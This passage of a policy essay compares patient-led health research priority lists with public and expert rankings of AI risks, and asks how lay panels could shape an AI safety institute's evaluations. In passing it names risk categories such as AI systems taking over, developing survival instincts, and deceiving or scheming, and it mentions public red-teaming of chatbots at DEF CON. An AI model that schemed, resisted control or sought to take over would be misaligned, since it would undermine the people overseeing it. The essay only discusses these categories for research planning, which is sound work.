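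Even a willing funder needs researchers who can do the work. Some calls based on a Top 10 drew a poor response, and one went unfunded because the funder had worded it badly without consulting the partnership. Where few researchers had the right skills, charities first tried to build up the field. The MS Society brought research groups together to plan a clinical trial, which an American charity eventually paid for. Another charity held an international workshop because few people were working on prevention.

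Partnerships also struggled to get researchers to notice their lists of priorities. Researchers paid more attention to journal articles than to reports written for patients, but some journals rejected partnerships' papers because the journals did not consider a list of priorities new knowledge. Small patient groups sometimes had nobody who could write a paper.

The Lyme disease partnership had the least success. Doctors disagree about what causes the chronic form and how to treat it, and the patient organisation that led the partnership could not persuade any clinical researcher to join the steering group. According to its leader, some seemed to feel that the exercise "shouldn't even be happening". The specialists who would have had to act on the priorities did not accept that the questions were open. The partnership finished in 2012, and by 2019 no research in the UK had addressed its priorities,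 although there was some interest abroad.

### Effects other than new studies

Partnerships also affected some of the people in them. Clinicians told Staley and colleagues that hearing from patients had changed how they practised, and one remembered learning how much a doctor's choice of words could frighten patients or give them hope. Patients gained confidence and often wanted to do more, though not all found a way to. Some charities began to involve patients in more of their work.

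A few partnerships affected policy directly. The tinnitus partnership found no clinical guidelines for children with the condition and gathered a group to write some. The Canadian dementia partnership influenced the national strategy on stigma and early treatment.

These accounts come from people who took part and were willing to talk about it, so they probably overstate how common such changes are. But they suggest that a list can be useful even when no funder responds, since the tinnitus group found a gap in the guidelines without needing a grant.

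### Whether the research would have happened anyway

*Overarching Priorities for Health and Care Research in the United Kingdom* notes that partnerships have reported funding moving towards their priorities. Knowing whether a priority list caused the move would require an estimate of what funders would have paid for without it. Tatum did not compare listed questions with unlisted ones. Staley and colleagues interviewed only people who had dealt with a partnership or its priorities. Bish and colleagues set out to map grants against a single list, which provides no comparison with a similar disease that had no list.

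It is hard to tell whether James Lind Alliance (JLA) partnerships changed which questions were studied. A condition gets a partnership because its supporters organise, and the same supporters also raise money and lobby funders, so the condition might have gained funding anyway. Records are also poor. As of 2020, Staley and colleagues knew of no formal audit of how many Top 10 questions had received funding. Researchers can also attach a JLA priority to a study they have already designed, so a match between the two does not show that the priority led to the study.

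The evaluators, Staley and Crowe, decided against judging partnerships by a single indicator because the partnerships had different aims. Some hoped to draw attention to a neglected condition, and others hoped to settle a dispute. That is a fair reason to study more than funding, but it does not answer the question about funding.

The asthma partnership is one of the best individual cases. Patients and clinicians put breathing exercises on their list, and a funder later paid for a randomised trial of them. Crowe and colleagues quote Stephen Holgate, who chaired a national group of respiratory researchers, as saying that without the partnership nobody would have identified breathing exercises as a subject with "so much enthusiastic support". Holgate knew the field, so this is good testimony about how the support came to light, but he did not say that no one would ever have run the trial.

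A better test would compare the questions ranked just inside a partnership's Top 10 with those just outside it. Most of the 101 completed partnerships that Crocker and colleagues checked had published the full ranking from the final workshop, so the data are often available. Which questions fall just inside the Top 10 depends partly on who attended the workshop, so questions on either side of the cutoff should be about equally important and equally easy to study. If those just inside won funding noticeably more often, the list itself would be the likeliest explanation.

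If 17% of the questions just inside the Top 10 later won funding, against 10% of those just outside, such a test would need about 370 questions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. If 100 partnerships had published full rankings, that would mean taking about four questions from each side of the cutoff in each ranking. The test would underestimate the effect, because many partnerships also publicise the questions that finished outside the Top 10.

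### A list that its authors carried out themselves

In children's emergency medicine, by contrast, the people who wrote the first list of research priorities also did the research. Paediatric Emergency Research UK and Ireland (PERUKI), a collaboration that runs studies across many hospitals, set its 2015 priorities by surveying its own members. All of them were health professionals, and no patients or parents took part.

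According to Sloane and colleagues, PERUKI's studies have since dealt with most of those priorities and helped to change national guidelines. The work they cite includes a randomised trial of two drugs for children with prolonged seizures and a study testing guidelines for children with rashes that do not fade under pressure, which can be a sign of serious infection. They don't count the priorities dealt with, and they write "many" in the abstract but "most" in the main text. Three of them were lead authors of the work they cite as evidence.

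Even if "most" means just over half, that is about three times Tatum's 17%. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since PERUKI had ten years and judged its own success, but the difference is large. The obvious explanation is that PERUKI's members had proposed the questions themselves, so nobody needed persuading that they mattered. The members also worked in the hospitals where the studies would take place, and presumably favoured questions they knew how to answer. Sloane and colleagues accept that some members may have had their own research agendas.

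When PERUKI came to replace the list, it used the JLA method and included families:

| | 2015 list | Refreshed list |
|---|---|---|
| Who took part | Health professionals in the network | Professionals, parents, carers, young people and adults with experience of the service |
| Method | Two rounds of online surveys | JLA partnership, December 2023 to September 2024 |
| Questions | 60, gathered from members | 655 submitted, 46 on the longlist, 18 at the workshop |
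| Research so far | Covers most of the list, according to Sloane and colleagues | Too early to judge |

Four of the new Top 10 questions are about particular medical problems: serious infection, mental health, severe injury, and wheeze or asthma. The other six are about how an emergency department works and treats people. They cover overcrowding, monitoring, communication with children and families, care for children with special educational needs and disabilities, triage (deciding who needs treatment first), and cooperation with services such as general practice. The question about serious infection ranked first, and a group of emergency doctors might well have chosen it too.

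Not everything new can be credited to families. The health service changed a great deal in ten years, and doctors also care about overcrowding. Professionals supplied 65% of the responses to the first survey and 73% of those to the second, although the usual scoring gave lay people's answers equal weight. Only four of the 20 steering group members were parents, and young people could not join because the meetings were in school hours. A young people's advisory group reviewed the surveys and questions instead. The first survey's prompt topics came partly from the 2015 exercise, and the organisers carried over any 2015 questions that research had not answered well enough.

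PERUKI plans to work from the new list for at least five years. This will allow a useful comparison, because the same network, with the same kind of hospitals and members, will have had one list made by professionals alone and one made with families. If PERUKI studies communication and overcrowding as thoroughly as it studied seizures, that would be good evidence that researchers will carry out an agenda that lay people helped to write. However, the new questions are broader, and Sloane and colleagues expect that researchers may find it harder to connect a specific study to them when applying for grants.

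### What this means for a body that does its own research

An AI safety institute is in some ways more like PERUKI than NIHR, because it employs many of the people who would act on its priorities. It would therefore avoid much of what stalled JLA lists. It would not need to reach researchers through journals or wait for someone to apply for a grant, and a panel's choice would not be left without a funder because each funder thought it was another's job.

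However, PERUKI's members studied the questions on their own list because they believed in it, and they might have studied many of them anyway, so their record is not evidence that specialists should choose alone. Staff at an institute who received a list from a lay panel would be more like the researchers Staley and colleagues heard about, who used a Top 10 to support what they already meant to do. A team already testing whether models help with fraud could cite the panel's concern about scams and change nothing. Risks that nobody at the institute had planned to test would better show whether the panel had changed anything.

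The institute could also act on some of the panel's choices more readily than others. Just as health funders may favour questions that suit a trial, an institute might favour risks it can test with a large set of automated prompts. It would then leave until last the harms that develop slowly or outside the conversation with a model, such as a person's growing dependence on a chatbot, even if the panel had ranked them first.

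The Lyme disease list suggests that patients' priorities may go unstudied when specialists or their superiors do not accept the subject. If a panel put bias first, for example, staff at the British institute might agree but be unable to act, because the government has ruled out a focus on bias. A partnership can at least take its list to another funder or country, as the Lyme patients tried to do, but a lay panel inside an institute could not do so unless the institute had agreed to publish the list.

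The most useful arrangement was at the charities with research budgets, where trustees knew the ten priorities and asked about progress on each. In an institute, the equivalent would be a senior official or outside committee that had seen the panel's list and expected an account of every item, including those the institute had decided not to test.

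## Whether the public would choose different AI risks from the experts

If lay people prioritized the same AI risks as specialists, a panel might make an institute's evaluation agenda more legitimate, but it would add no new subjects. If they chose very different risks, the institute would need to know why, because they may know something that specialists have missed or may have answered a different question. The closest precedent is an American exercise in 2023 that asked the public what to evaluate.

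### What a thousand Americans chose

The Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that tries out ways for the public to influence technology, ran the exercise with OpenAI as its main audience. It wanted to know which harms from large language models (the systems behind chatbots) Americans wanted to measure and reduce. Its *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) explains that the organisers focused on evaluations because an evaluation is specific enough to act on and researchers can build a separate one for each concern.

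They recruited a sample of 1,000 people that matched the census on age, gender, income and region, and ran the vote over two weeks in June 2023. Participants voted on ways to complete a sentence about "making AI safe for the public" that ended "I want to make sure…". The voting website, All Our Ideas, shows two statements side by side for the voter to choose between, and scores each statement by its ratio of wins to losses. Voters could also add their own statements for others to vote on.

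The organisers wrote 92 of the 136 statements in the final pool to get the voting started, and participants added the other 44. The organisers' statements covered types of harm, who might suffer them, and who should measure them and how often. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse, and statements that nobody could act on, such as the view that humankind should not be "dabbling in AI AT ALL".

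Participants had written all five of the highest-scoring statements:

| What voters wanted to make sure of | Score |
|---|---|
| People fully understand what AI systems are and how they work, since over-reliance on something they don't understand is "a huge concern" | 67 |
| Regulation is sufficient to make AI a positive for society | 66 |
| Controls can check facts, detect hate speech and planned violence, and refuse harmful questions | 64 |
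| AI helps people and does not hurt them | 64 |
| Nobody uses AI for subversive purposes, and its developers are open about what each part does | 63 |

If it made no difference who wrote a statement, the chance of participants writing all five winning statements would be about 0.3%. *AI Risk Prioritization*, by Citizens Foundation, the organisation behind the voting site, concludes that the public had expanded the expert agenda. That conclusion is too strong, because the winning statements are mostly broader than the organisers' and contain little that is new. Hardly anyone would vote against AI helping people, so a statement like that will usually beat one about a particular harm.

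### Governance and over-reliance

The organisers sorted the statements into 15 categories and averaged the scores. Oversight came first, followed by understanding and governance, all of which are about how to handle risks. Misuse, in fourth place, was the highest-ranked category that described a risk. The Collective Intelligence Project concluded that people cared more about good governance than about any specific harm.

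It also reported that people wanted regulation and rejected a "Wild West". The lowest-scoring statement, with 20, called for scrapping regulations and letting AI "run wild". But a statement that AI was dangerous and needed regulating like nuclear weapons had the third-lowest score, 35, so voters seem to have wanted fairly ordinary rules.

The finding on over-reliance is weaker than it looks. The top statement combined two ideas, and many voters may have chosen it because they wanted people to understand AI. The category closest to over-reliance, the effect of AI on thinking skills, contained only three statements and came 12th of 15. A statement about people becoming too attached to chatbots as friends or romantic partners scored 37, one of the five lowest scores.

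Small changes in wording also had a large effect on the rankings. A statement about making sure that nobody used AI to spread misinformation came eighth, while one about disinformation came 35th. Disinformation differs slightly because it is deliberate, but few people would put one near the top of a list and the other well below it.

A category called "advanced AI", which included systems taking over or developing survival instincts, came sixth. Of the 11 categories that described risks, it ranked third, ahead of bias and effects on jobs and the economy. This counts against the fear that a lay panel would ignore disasters nobody has experienced. The timing may have raised its ranking, since leading AI researchers and company heads had publicly compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war only weeks earlier, and opinions formed from that month's news might not last.

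### What OpenAI promised and did

OpenAI agreed to be a "committed audience", which meant it would join a discussion with participants, consider the results and respond to them. It did not promise to build any evaluation. The organisers had told people during recruitment that the process would inform decisions at leading AI labs, which was more than OpenAI had agreed to.

The discussion had six participants, all volunteers. The organisers chose them from the first few people to respond, after short conversations to check that they were serious. One feared that AI chatbots would stop people thinking independently, as satellite navigation had stopped them memorising routes, and said she could see herself "falling into that same trap". Another worried that governments and other institutions would come to rely on AI for decisions and that people would lose control over their lives.

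One of the Collective Intelligence Project's six recommendations was that companies and researchers develop evaluations for over-reliance. OpenAI replied that it had already discussed the risk in the documentation for GPT-4, then its leading model, and agreed that there was "a need for more thorough evaluation". It said it had sent the poll to some ChatGPT users, and pointed to its existing work on AI literacy and public input. It did not name a test it would build or set a date or budget.

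It is unclear whether an evaluation followed the vote. The Collective Intelligence Project published its report in October 2023, four months after the vote, which was probably too soon for an evaluation to have taken place. Citizens Foundation's later account repeats the recommendations but names no evaluation that came from them. Even if OpenAI later tested for over-reliance, the test alone would not show that the vote had caused it, since the company already recognised the risk. Health researchers have the same difficulty in telling whether a Top 10 list led to a funded study that matches one of its questions.

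OpenAI had treated the exercise as a pilot, which is how Andresen (2023) described the partnership in *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence*, a post on the company's forum. Although the organisers had secured only a reply in this case, they wrote in *Alignment Assemblies*, the Collective Intelligence Project's review of its first nine months of such work, that they meant to tie each process to a concrete decision.

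Two years later, OpenAI did change its Model Spec, the document that sets out how it wants its models to behave, in response to the public. *Collective alignment* (2025) surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world on how the models should behave and compared their views with the document. OpenAI reported that people largely agreed with the Model Spec and that the company had changed it where they did not. OpenAI was judging its own work, and the survey was about how a chatbot should behave, not which risks to test for. But the results were much easier to act on than a general worry about over-reliance, because they applied directly to a text that OpenAI could edit.

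### Polls and panels

Polls reach more people, but they usually measure worry without asking people to choose between risks. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* compares the views of 5,410 American adults, surveyed in August 2024, with those of 1,013 AI experts, surveyed between August and October. Pew defined experts as people in the United States who had shown expertise through their work or research, and found them through lists of authors and presenters at AI events.

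The American public was far more concerned than the experts about the growing use of AI, and far less enthusiastic. But the two groups agreed on several matters, including concern about bias and misinformation. Peter Kyle had said that the AI Security Institute's change of focus, which dropped bias, matched what the public expected. American opinion is only weak evidence about Britain, but it suggests that neither the public nor specialists would necessarily have dropped bias.

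The British programme Public Voices in AI ran a national survey of more than 3,500 people and worked with community researchers in Belfast, Brixton and Southampton. It also surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers around the world about the benefits and harms of AI, and about what they thought the public believed. Comparing the researchers' guesses with the public's answers could show whether researchers understand the public's priorities well enough to speak for the public. The programme also reviewed over 300 existing studies, partly to see whose views those studies had left out.

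Unlike a poll, a panel gives people time to ask questions and argue before reaching a view. Connected by Data convened the People's Panel on AI in 2023, and Public Voices in AI later worked with it and presented it as an example of "meaningful public inclusion". That praise is for how the panel involved people, and it doesn't include a ranking of risks that an institute could compare with the experts' lists.

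### Lists that experts made alone

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came out of an April 2025 conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. The participants included academics, government officials and staff from AI companies and civil society groups. A committee of eight scientists wrote a draft, and the participants commented on it in writing and in person. The final document lists every contributor with an institution and none as a member of the public.

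The scientists limited themselves to technical research and left out policy. Their section on assessing risk covers loss of control and dangerous capabilities, such as knowledge useful for cyber attacks or biological weapons. They also call for field tests of how AI affects jobs, inequality, misinformation, privacy, mental health and education. Education, the main worry of the lay panel at Public Voices in AI, was therefore on the experts' list too. But the scientists did not rank these subjects, so an institute with a limited budget could follow their document and still put education last.

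O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, did rank areas of technical research on AI reliability and security. They invited 515 researchers, and 53 rated some of the 105 areas. Respondents scored each area from 1 to 5 for importance and for tractability, meaning whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to give each area a "promise" score.

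Research on predicting which new abilities will emerge as models grow came first, followed by evaluations for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, evaluations of deception and scheming, monitoring of AI agents, and cyber evaluations. Although 53 experts took part, only three to 16 of them rated each of the top 15 areas. Three rated the importance of the top area, and all of them gave it full marks. If one had given it a 4, it would have come third.

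The method also ranked some important subjects lower. Experts gave access control, which keeps unauthorised people away from AI models, 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability. The low tractability score kept it out of the top 15, but a funder with more money or time would have reason to include it.

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues recruited a broader group of 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see how others answered and why, and can then revise their own answers. Of the 272 participants, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025.

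The experts considered 24 risks but rated the severity only of those they knew about. They divided 100 percentage points for each risk among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, catastrophic, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy and rights. Three risks tied for the highest average severity: dangerous capabilities, competition between developers or states, and weapons and cyber attacks. Concentration of power came next, followed by false information. The averages for these five ranged only from 3.44 to 3.49 out of 5, so their order means very little.

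Experts who agree that AI is dangerous can still disagree widely about which risks to prioritize. When Saeri and colleagues asked all the experts to pick the three risks that concerned them most, only 27% chose weapons and cyber attacks, the most common answer. Concentration of power followed with 24%, and disinformation with 22%.

### Where the lists agree and part

| Subject | 1,000 Americans, 2023 | 272 experts, 2025 | 53 experts, 2024–25 |
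|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons, cyber attacks and other misuse | Highest category of risk | First among top concerns, joint first for severity | Weapons evaluations second, cyber evaluations fifth |
| Highly capable AI acting against people's interests | "Advanced AI" third of 11 risk categories | Dangerous capabilities joint first for severity | Evaluations of deception and scheming third |
| False information | One statement 8th of 136, a similar one 35th | Fifth for severity | Not in the top 15 |
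| Power and competition in the AI industry | Fourth of 11 risk categories | Competition joint first for severity, concentrated power fourth | Outside the survey's scope |
| Over-reliance | Part of the top statement | Eighth among top concerns, 20th for severity | Not in the top 15 |
| Missing from the exercise | How likely each harm is, and calls to stop building AI | Which risks people can reduce, and at what cost | Governance and effects on society |

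The lay and expert lists agree about misuse, and the risks of very capable AI rank fairly high on all three. Both are also the core of what the AI Security Institute already tests. The lists differ most clearly on governance, but O'Brien and colleagues deliberately left it out, so their experts could not rank it. Saeri and colleagues included it, and their experts thought that failures of governance and competition between developers each had a 14% to 17% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. This broader group of experts was not far from the public on governance.

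Over-reliance is the best candidate for a risk the public would add. The institute's 2025 agenda includes it, though there is no evidence that the American vote influenced the agenda. It could have, since the Collective Intelligence Project listed the British government's Frontier AI Taskforce, which became the institute, as a partner.

### Explaining the differences

The wording of the question probably explains a good deal. In the Delphi study, over-reliance and unsafe use came eighth when experts chose their top concerns but 20th when they rated severity. Wording may not explain the whole gap, because all the experts chose top concerns but only those with relevant knowledge rated each risk's severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may worry more about risks outside their own field, or that experts were weighing something the severity scale did not capture. They also accept that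 a security disaster is easier to imagine at the top of the scale than a gradual social change.

The American vote had a different bias. Its wording, "I want to make sure", invited people to name safeguards, which probably helped oversight and governance rank above particular harms. Those categories might not have won if the organisers had asked which harm worried people most, as Saeri and colleagues did.

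The organisers' opening statements had a more limited effect. They made up two-thirds of the pool but none of the top five. They still influenced the results, because many of them described one narrow concern that would suit an evaluation, which gave participants' broad statements an advantage. The organisers also moderated the pool, and by removing objections to AI as such they made the public look more willing to accept the technology on the right terms. An institute might also remove these objections, since it could hardly evaluate a wish that AI did not exist, but it would need to report them somewhere.

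Differences in knowledge must also play a part. One of the six people who met OpenAI had believed he could teach a chatbot new traits by talking to it, and somebody who thinks this may misjudge which harms are likely. Experts can also misunderstand what they are rating. Saeri and colleagues included possible harm to AI systems among the 24 risks, although their severity scale covered only harm to people and institutions. Several experts said their ratings reflected confusion about the question, and Saeri and colleagues left the results out of their main figures.

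Knowledge alone cannot explain why experts disagree so much about how worried to be. The experts Pew Research Center surveyed were active across AI and were much less concerned than the public. Those surveyed by Saeri and colleagues worked specifically on AI risk, and they gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. An institute could take advice from either group and describe the result as expert opinion. Experts' views also vary with their employer. Pew Research Center found that those in private companies differed from others over whether companies would develop AI responsibly.

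Expert lists reflect values even when the lists look purely technical. O'Brien and colleagues defined severe harm as more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage. Taken literally, this equates one death with $100 million in damage. Saeri and colleagues' threshold for catastrophe, a million deaths or $100 billion, equates one death with $100,000. Neither group meant these figures as prices for a life, and Saeri and colleagues say their thresholds for different kinds of harm may not be equivalent. But anyone who follows the definitions has to accept some such comparison, and the two surveys' figures differ by a factor of a thousand. A lay panel could at least argue about the comparison openly before scoring began.

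### Whether learning and discussion narrow the gap

Discussion at the meeting with OpenAI made a vague concern more precise. "Over reliance" in the winning statement could have meant many things. By the end, the participants had described losing the ability to think critically, trusting unreliable answers, and letting institutions hand over decisions, which are much closer to things a researcher could study. But the organisers did not ask them, or anyone else, to vote again, so the exercise cannot show whether learning about AI would have brought the public's ranking closer to the experts'.

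The Delphi study is better evidence about the effects of discussion, although all its participants were experts. They saw each other's ratings and reasons twice, which gave them a chance to clear up misunderstandings. They largely agreed about who was most vulnerable to AI risks and who was most responsible for dealing with them. But when they rated severity in the final round, they still disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe. They disagreed more about risks with no past cases to count, such as AI systems pursuing the wrong goals, than about those with a record, such as cybercrime.

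Saeri and colleagues distinguish disagreements that evidence could in principle settle from those that depend on values. They see disagreement over who is exposed to a risk as mostly about evidence, and disagreement over who should be responsible as mostly about values. A briefing could tell a lay panel how many people lose money to fraud and how much current models help someone trying to make a weapon. Members' views on those points should move towards the experts' if the experts have good evidence. The briefing would not settle how to weigh a small chance of disaster against a common harm, and specialists still disagreed about the size of that chance after three rounds of discussion.

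## Whether the choice of questions can be kept apart from technical judgement

The proposal lets lay people choose the risks and leaves the testing to specialists, so it depends on being able to separate the two jobs. In practice, somebody names a concern, a group ranks it against others, a team translates it into a test, and somebody judges the result.

| Act | Specialist knowledge needed | Value judgement needed |
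|---|---|---|
| Naming a concern | Little for harms people have met, much more for harms nobody has experienced | Little, since anyone can raise a concern |
| Ranking it | Some, to estimate how likely and how severe each harm is | A great deal, to weigh one harm against another |
| Translating it into a test | A great deal, to design something that measures reliably | Some, to decide which part of the concern the test must capture |
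| Judging the result | A great deal, to tell a real effect from chance | A great deal, to say how much harm is too much |

Translation is harder to share than ranking, because it looks purely technical and the value judgement in it is easy to miss.

### Where health priorities lost their meaning

In health research, patients' questions seem to have lost their meaning most often when they were turned into studies. Staley and colleagues, who interviewed people involved in JLA partnerships, describe three steps between a published priority and a study: working out which parts of the subject remain unanswered, narrowing the priority to a focused question, and designing a project to answer it. Many partnerships held workshops with researchers to do this. Several invited clinicians, but few invited patients or carers, which surprised the interviewers.

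The partnership on mental health in children and young people gave eighth place to a question about how parenting styles affect the results of young people's treatment. When the partnership's leader talked to funders, they seemed to mistake this question for a more familiar one about parents who had mental health problems themselves, which researchers had already studied a good deal.

The badly worded call that went unfunded was also badly translated, because no researcher could write a proposal to fit it. An experienced researcher might have spotted the fault, so the case is less informative about patients, but it shows that a funder can translate a question badly even by technical standards.

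When NIHR turned the childhood disability partnership's question about continence problems into a funding call, it asked for a survey of what the health service was doing. Parents of disabled children who were helping researchers prepare a bid pointed out that the survey would miss whatever families did for themselves. The researchers included this point in their application and won the funding, and two of the parents became co-investigators. The parents did not need to know how to design a survey to see the gap, because they knew that families manage much of the problem without the health service.

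These are three stories from 20 interviews, and nobody has counted how often each act goes wrong. But translation is plausibly the weak point. The JLA's rules protect patients' influence while partnerships collect and rank questions. Staley and colleagues wrote in 2020 that the steps after publication were newer and less developed. Patients therefore had little protection once researchers took over.

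### Three tests of overreliance

The same thing could happen to overreliance, the worry that ranked first in the American vote of 2023. The Collective Intelligence Project defined it as taking less part in decisions, accepting a model's output uncritically, and neglecting other sources of information, and listed loss of skill as a possible consequence. An institute that received only the word "overreliance" could reasonably build at least three different tests.

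The quickest evaluation would measure whether people accept wrong answers. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) describes five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers picked details that people seldom write about online, so that the AI model would nearly always be wrong.

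In one experiment, people without AI declined 44% of the questions, while people who could ask for AI advice declined 3%. In another, people answered 28% of the questions correctly without AI and 10% with it, yet their average confidence score was about 30 without AI and 76 with it. Some participants earned 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. They asked for advice less often and did better, but those with access to AI still declined no more than 8% of the questions.

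A test for loss of skill takes far longer. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 bowel examinations, first without AI, then with software that points out possible polyps (growths that can become cancerous), then without it again. The less experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 32% of examinations before the software, 40% with it and 36% afterwards. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change between the first and last periods. The software made no significant difference to experienced doctors at any stage.

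A Polish study found the opposite. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, 19 experienced doctors working without AI found adenomas, a common type of polyp, in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before their clinics introduced AI and in 22.4% in the three months after. Neither study assigned doctors at random to work with or without AI, so changes in the patients or the season might explain part of either result.

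*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports a shorter version of this test, using randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. AI help improved participants' results at first, but they did worse without it afterwards and were more likely to give up.

An institute could also measure whether people ignore other sources. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), two of whom gave the AI Security Institute as an affiliation, suggest recording whether users click on the sources a chatbot cites and whether they ask follow-up questions. They argue that people who rely heavily on a chatbot and seldom check it may be relying on it too much, even if the usual measures look fine. But counting clicks would miss someone who rang a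 pharmacist or looked in a book, and the counts would need careful interpretation, because a user who has found a chatbot dependable on a subject has some reason to check less. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) similarly criticises outcome-based measures because they cannot separate reasoned reliance from blind compliance.

### What the participants meant

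These tests could give conflicting results for the same chatbot. People might follow its wrong answers in a single session but lose no skill over a year, or check every source and still gradually lose the ability to do the work themselves.

Two of the people who discussed the vote with OpenAI had fears that the quickest test would miss. One woman compared chatbots to satellite navigation, which is usually right. The other participant feared that people would lose control over their lives, yet expected AI to make better decisions than people could, adding, "Maybe it is better, but it also scares me a lot."

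A test that depends on wrong answers can't measure either fear. If models made fewer mistakes, they would mislead fewer people, and an institute could truthfully report that overreliance on wrong answers was falling. Meanwhile, people might be handing over more of their thinking to machines, which is what these two participants feared.

This could happen without anyone being careless. Ibrahim and colleagues use "overreliance" for particular failures of judgement, such as accepting wrong output, and "overdependence" for a lasting habit of letting a machine replace one's own judgement and learning. The woman who talked about satellite navigation was mostly describing overdependence. A specialist who followed the research definition of overreliance would therefore study a different problem from the one she raised, however competent the work.

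The test for skill loss comes closest to what she meant, but finding polyps is a narrow skill, and she was worried about people's ability to form their own opinions. Measuring that would take years, and researchers would first have to agree on what counts as independent thinking. An institute with a deadline would have good practical reasons to choose the film questions instead.

Some concerns may not fit any test of a model. None of the three tests would show whether governments were handing decisions over to AI. The Collective Intelligence Project suggested evaluating whether models can be explained to address concerns about whether people understand AI, but accepted that this covered only part of the matter. It concluded that the public's top concerns tended to go beyond what evaluations could cover.

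### The case for and against a lay check

One remedy would be to show the planned test to the people who raised the concern and ask whether it captures what they meant. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, offer a way to do this without asking lay people to build anything. They argue that evaluating AI is like measuring abstract ideas, such as democracy, in the social sciences, and they divide the work of turning an idea into a test into two stages. First, people settle what the idea will mean and which observable signs will count as evidence of it. Then specialists build the instruments, such as scoring rules or software that classifies answers.

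Wallach and colleagues say that users and members of marginalised groups can take part in the first stage, but that people outside machine learning may find the instruments hard to engage with. In their main example, a team that wants to measure text that demeans social groups lists the forms such text takes. Disabled people might tell the team to include calling them "inspirational", which an engineer could easily take for a compliment.

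Specialists also have no settled method for turning questions into tests, so outsiders would not be disturbing one. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to compare language models. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but the reviewers judged 48% of those definitions to be contested. Only 53% of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. The review covered academic conference papers, so a government institute may do better. But where experts disagree about what a word like "harmlessness" means, choosing a definition is partly a choice about what matters.

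However, the two stages soon overlap. Wallach and colleagues accept that teams often revise a definition once they discover what is feasible and affordable. A panel that approved a definition in March might find in September that the test measured something else, and it could prevent this only by following the technical work.

Lay people might also reject a sound test because it looks odd. Someone worried about critical thinking would probably object to questions about films, but Marcoccia and colleagues chose them for a technical reason, which was that the AI often got them wrong. If it had usually been right, following its advice would have been sensible, and the results would have shown little about excessive trust.

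Other design choices matter more than a lay reader could be expected to notice. When the same researchers asked people to rate their confidence after each answer, those without AI declined to answer only 17% of the questions, compared with 36% and 44% in the two earlier experiments. The researchers suspected that the request had encouraged guessing, and dropped it from the next experiment. Panel members would need so much training to judge details like this that they would no longer be lay people in any useful sense. The two parents on the continence study probably improved it, but as co-investigators they could no longer check it as outsiders.

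The check still seems worth having if it is limited to meaning. The people who raised a concern could read a plain description of what the test would record, then say whether a bad result would be the thing they feared and whether a good result would reassure them. They would not need to understand sampling or scoring. In the overreliance example, the woman who talked about satellite navigation could have said at once that a good score on film questions would not reassure her. Similar questions would probably have revealed that the funders had misread parenting styles, though not necessarily that the wording of the unfunded call was unusable.

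### Who decides that a result is worrying

When people judge a result, they can easily confuse the technical question of whether the data show a real change with the question of how large a change should worry anyone, which is mostly about values.

Pedersen and colleagues concluded that doctors had not lost skill. But for the less experienced doctors, the data were compatible with odds of finding a polyp anywhere from 21% lower to 34% higher after the AI software was removed. Three of these seven doctors carried out 25 or fewer examinations in the final period, which helps to explain the wide range. Calculating that range takes a statistician, but a patient is as entitled as a statistician to say whether a possible 21% fall in the odds is small enough to ignore.

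The seriousness of a result also depends on the setting. A drop from 28% to 10% in correct answers about films is harmless in itself, but the same drop in answers about drug doses would be alarming. Ibrahim and colleagues make the similar point that slower mental arithmetic may not matter much, because calculators are reliable and mistakes usually do little harm. Whether calculators are reliable is a factual question, but people can disagree about which losses matter.

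There are good reasons to be wary of lay judgement here. Before the Norwegian doctors had the software, the six experienced ones found polyps in anywhere from 12% to 37% of examinations. Someone who did not know how much the rate varied could mistake one doctor's ordinary bad month for evidence of harm. Specialists may also have to decide whether a test is sound enough to rely on, though that decision is not purely technical. Wallach and colleagues say that there is no definitive answer to how valid a test must be, and that the standard should be higher when the stakes are higher.

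The most workable division would be for members of the public to help decide, before the test, how much harm would matter, and for specialists to report whether the results reach that level. Setting the level beforehand would also make it harder for an institute to explain away an awkward result. The AI Security Institute cannot stop a release, so the level would mainly affect what its staff told ministers and how urgently.

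### Why public red-teaming answers a different question

Some organisers have instead involved the public at the testing stage, through red-teaming. In August 2023, visitors to DEF CON, a large computer security conference in the United States, tried to make chatbots from leading developers misbehave. The following February, a smaller event in the Greenwood district of Tulsa, Oklahoma, combined this kind of testing with discussion of how AI might be used in Black communities.

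Red-teaming shows what a particular system does wrong when particular people probe it. If a participant gets a chatbot to give the wrong date for an election, the developer can fix the fault, but finding it does not show whether an institute should spend more time on false information about voting than on fraud. At DEF CON, experts had set the categories of failure beforehand, so the organisers had already made the choice that the public would help make under the proposal.

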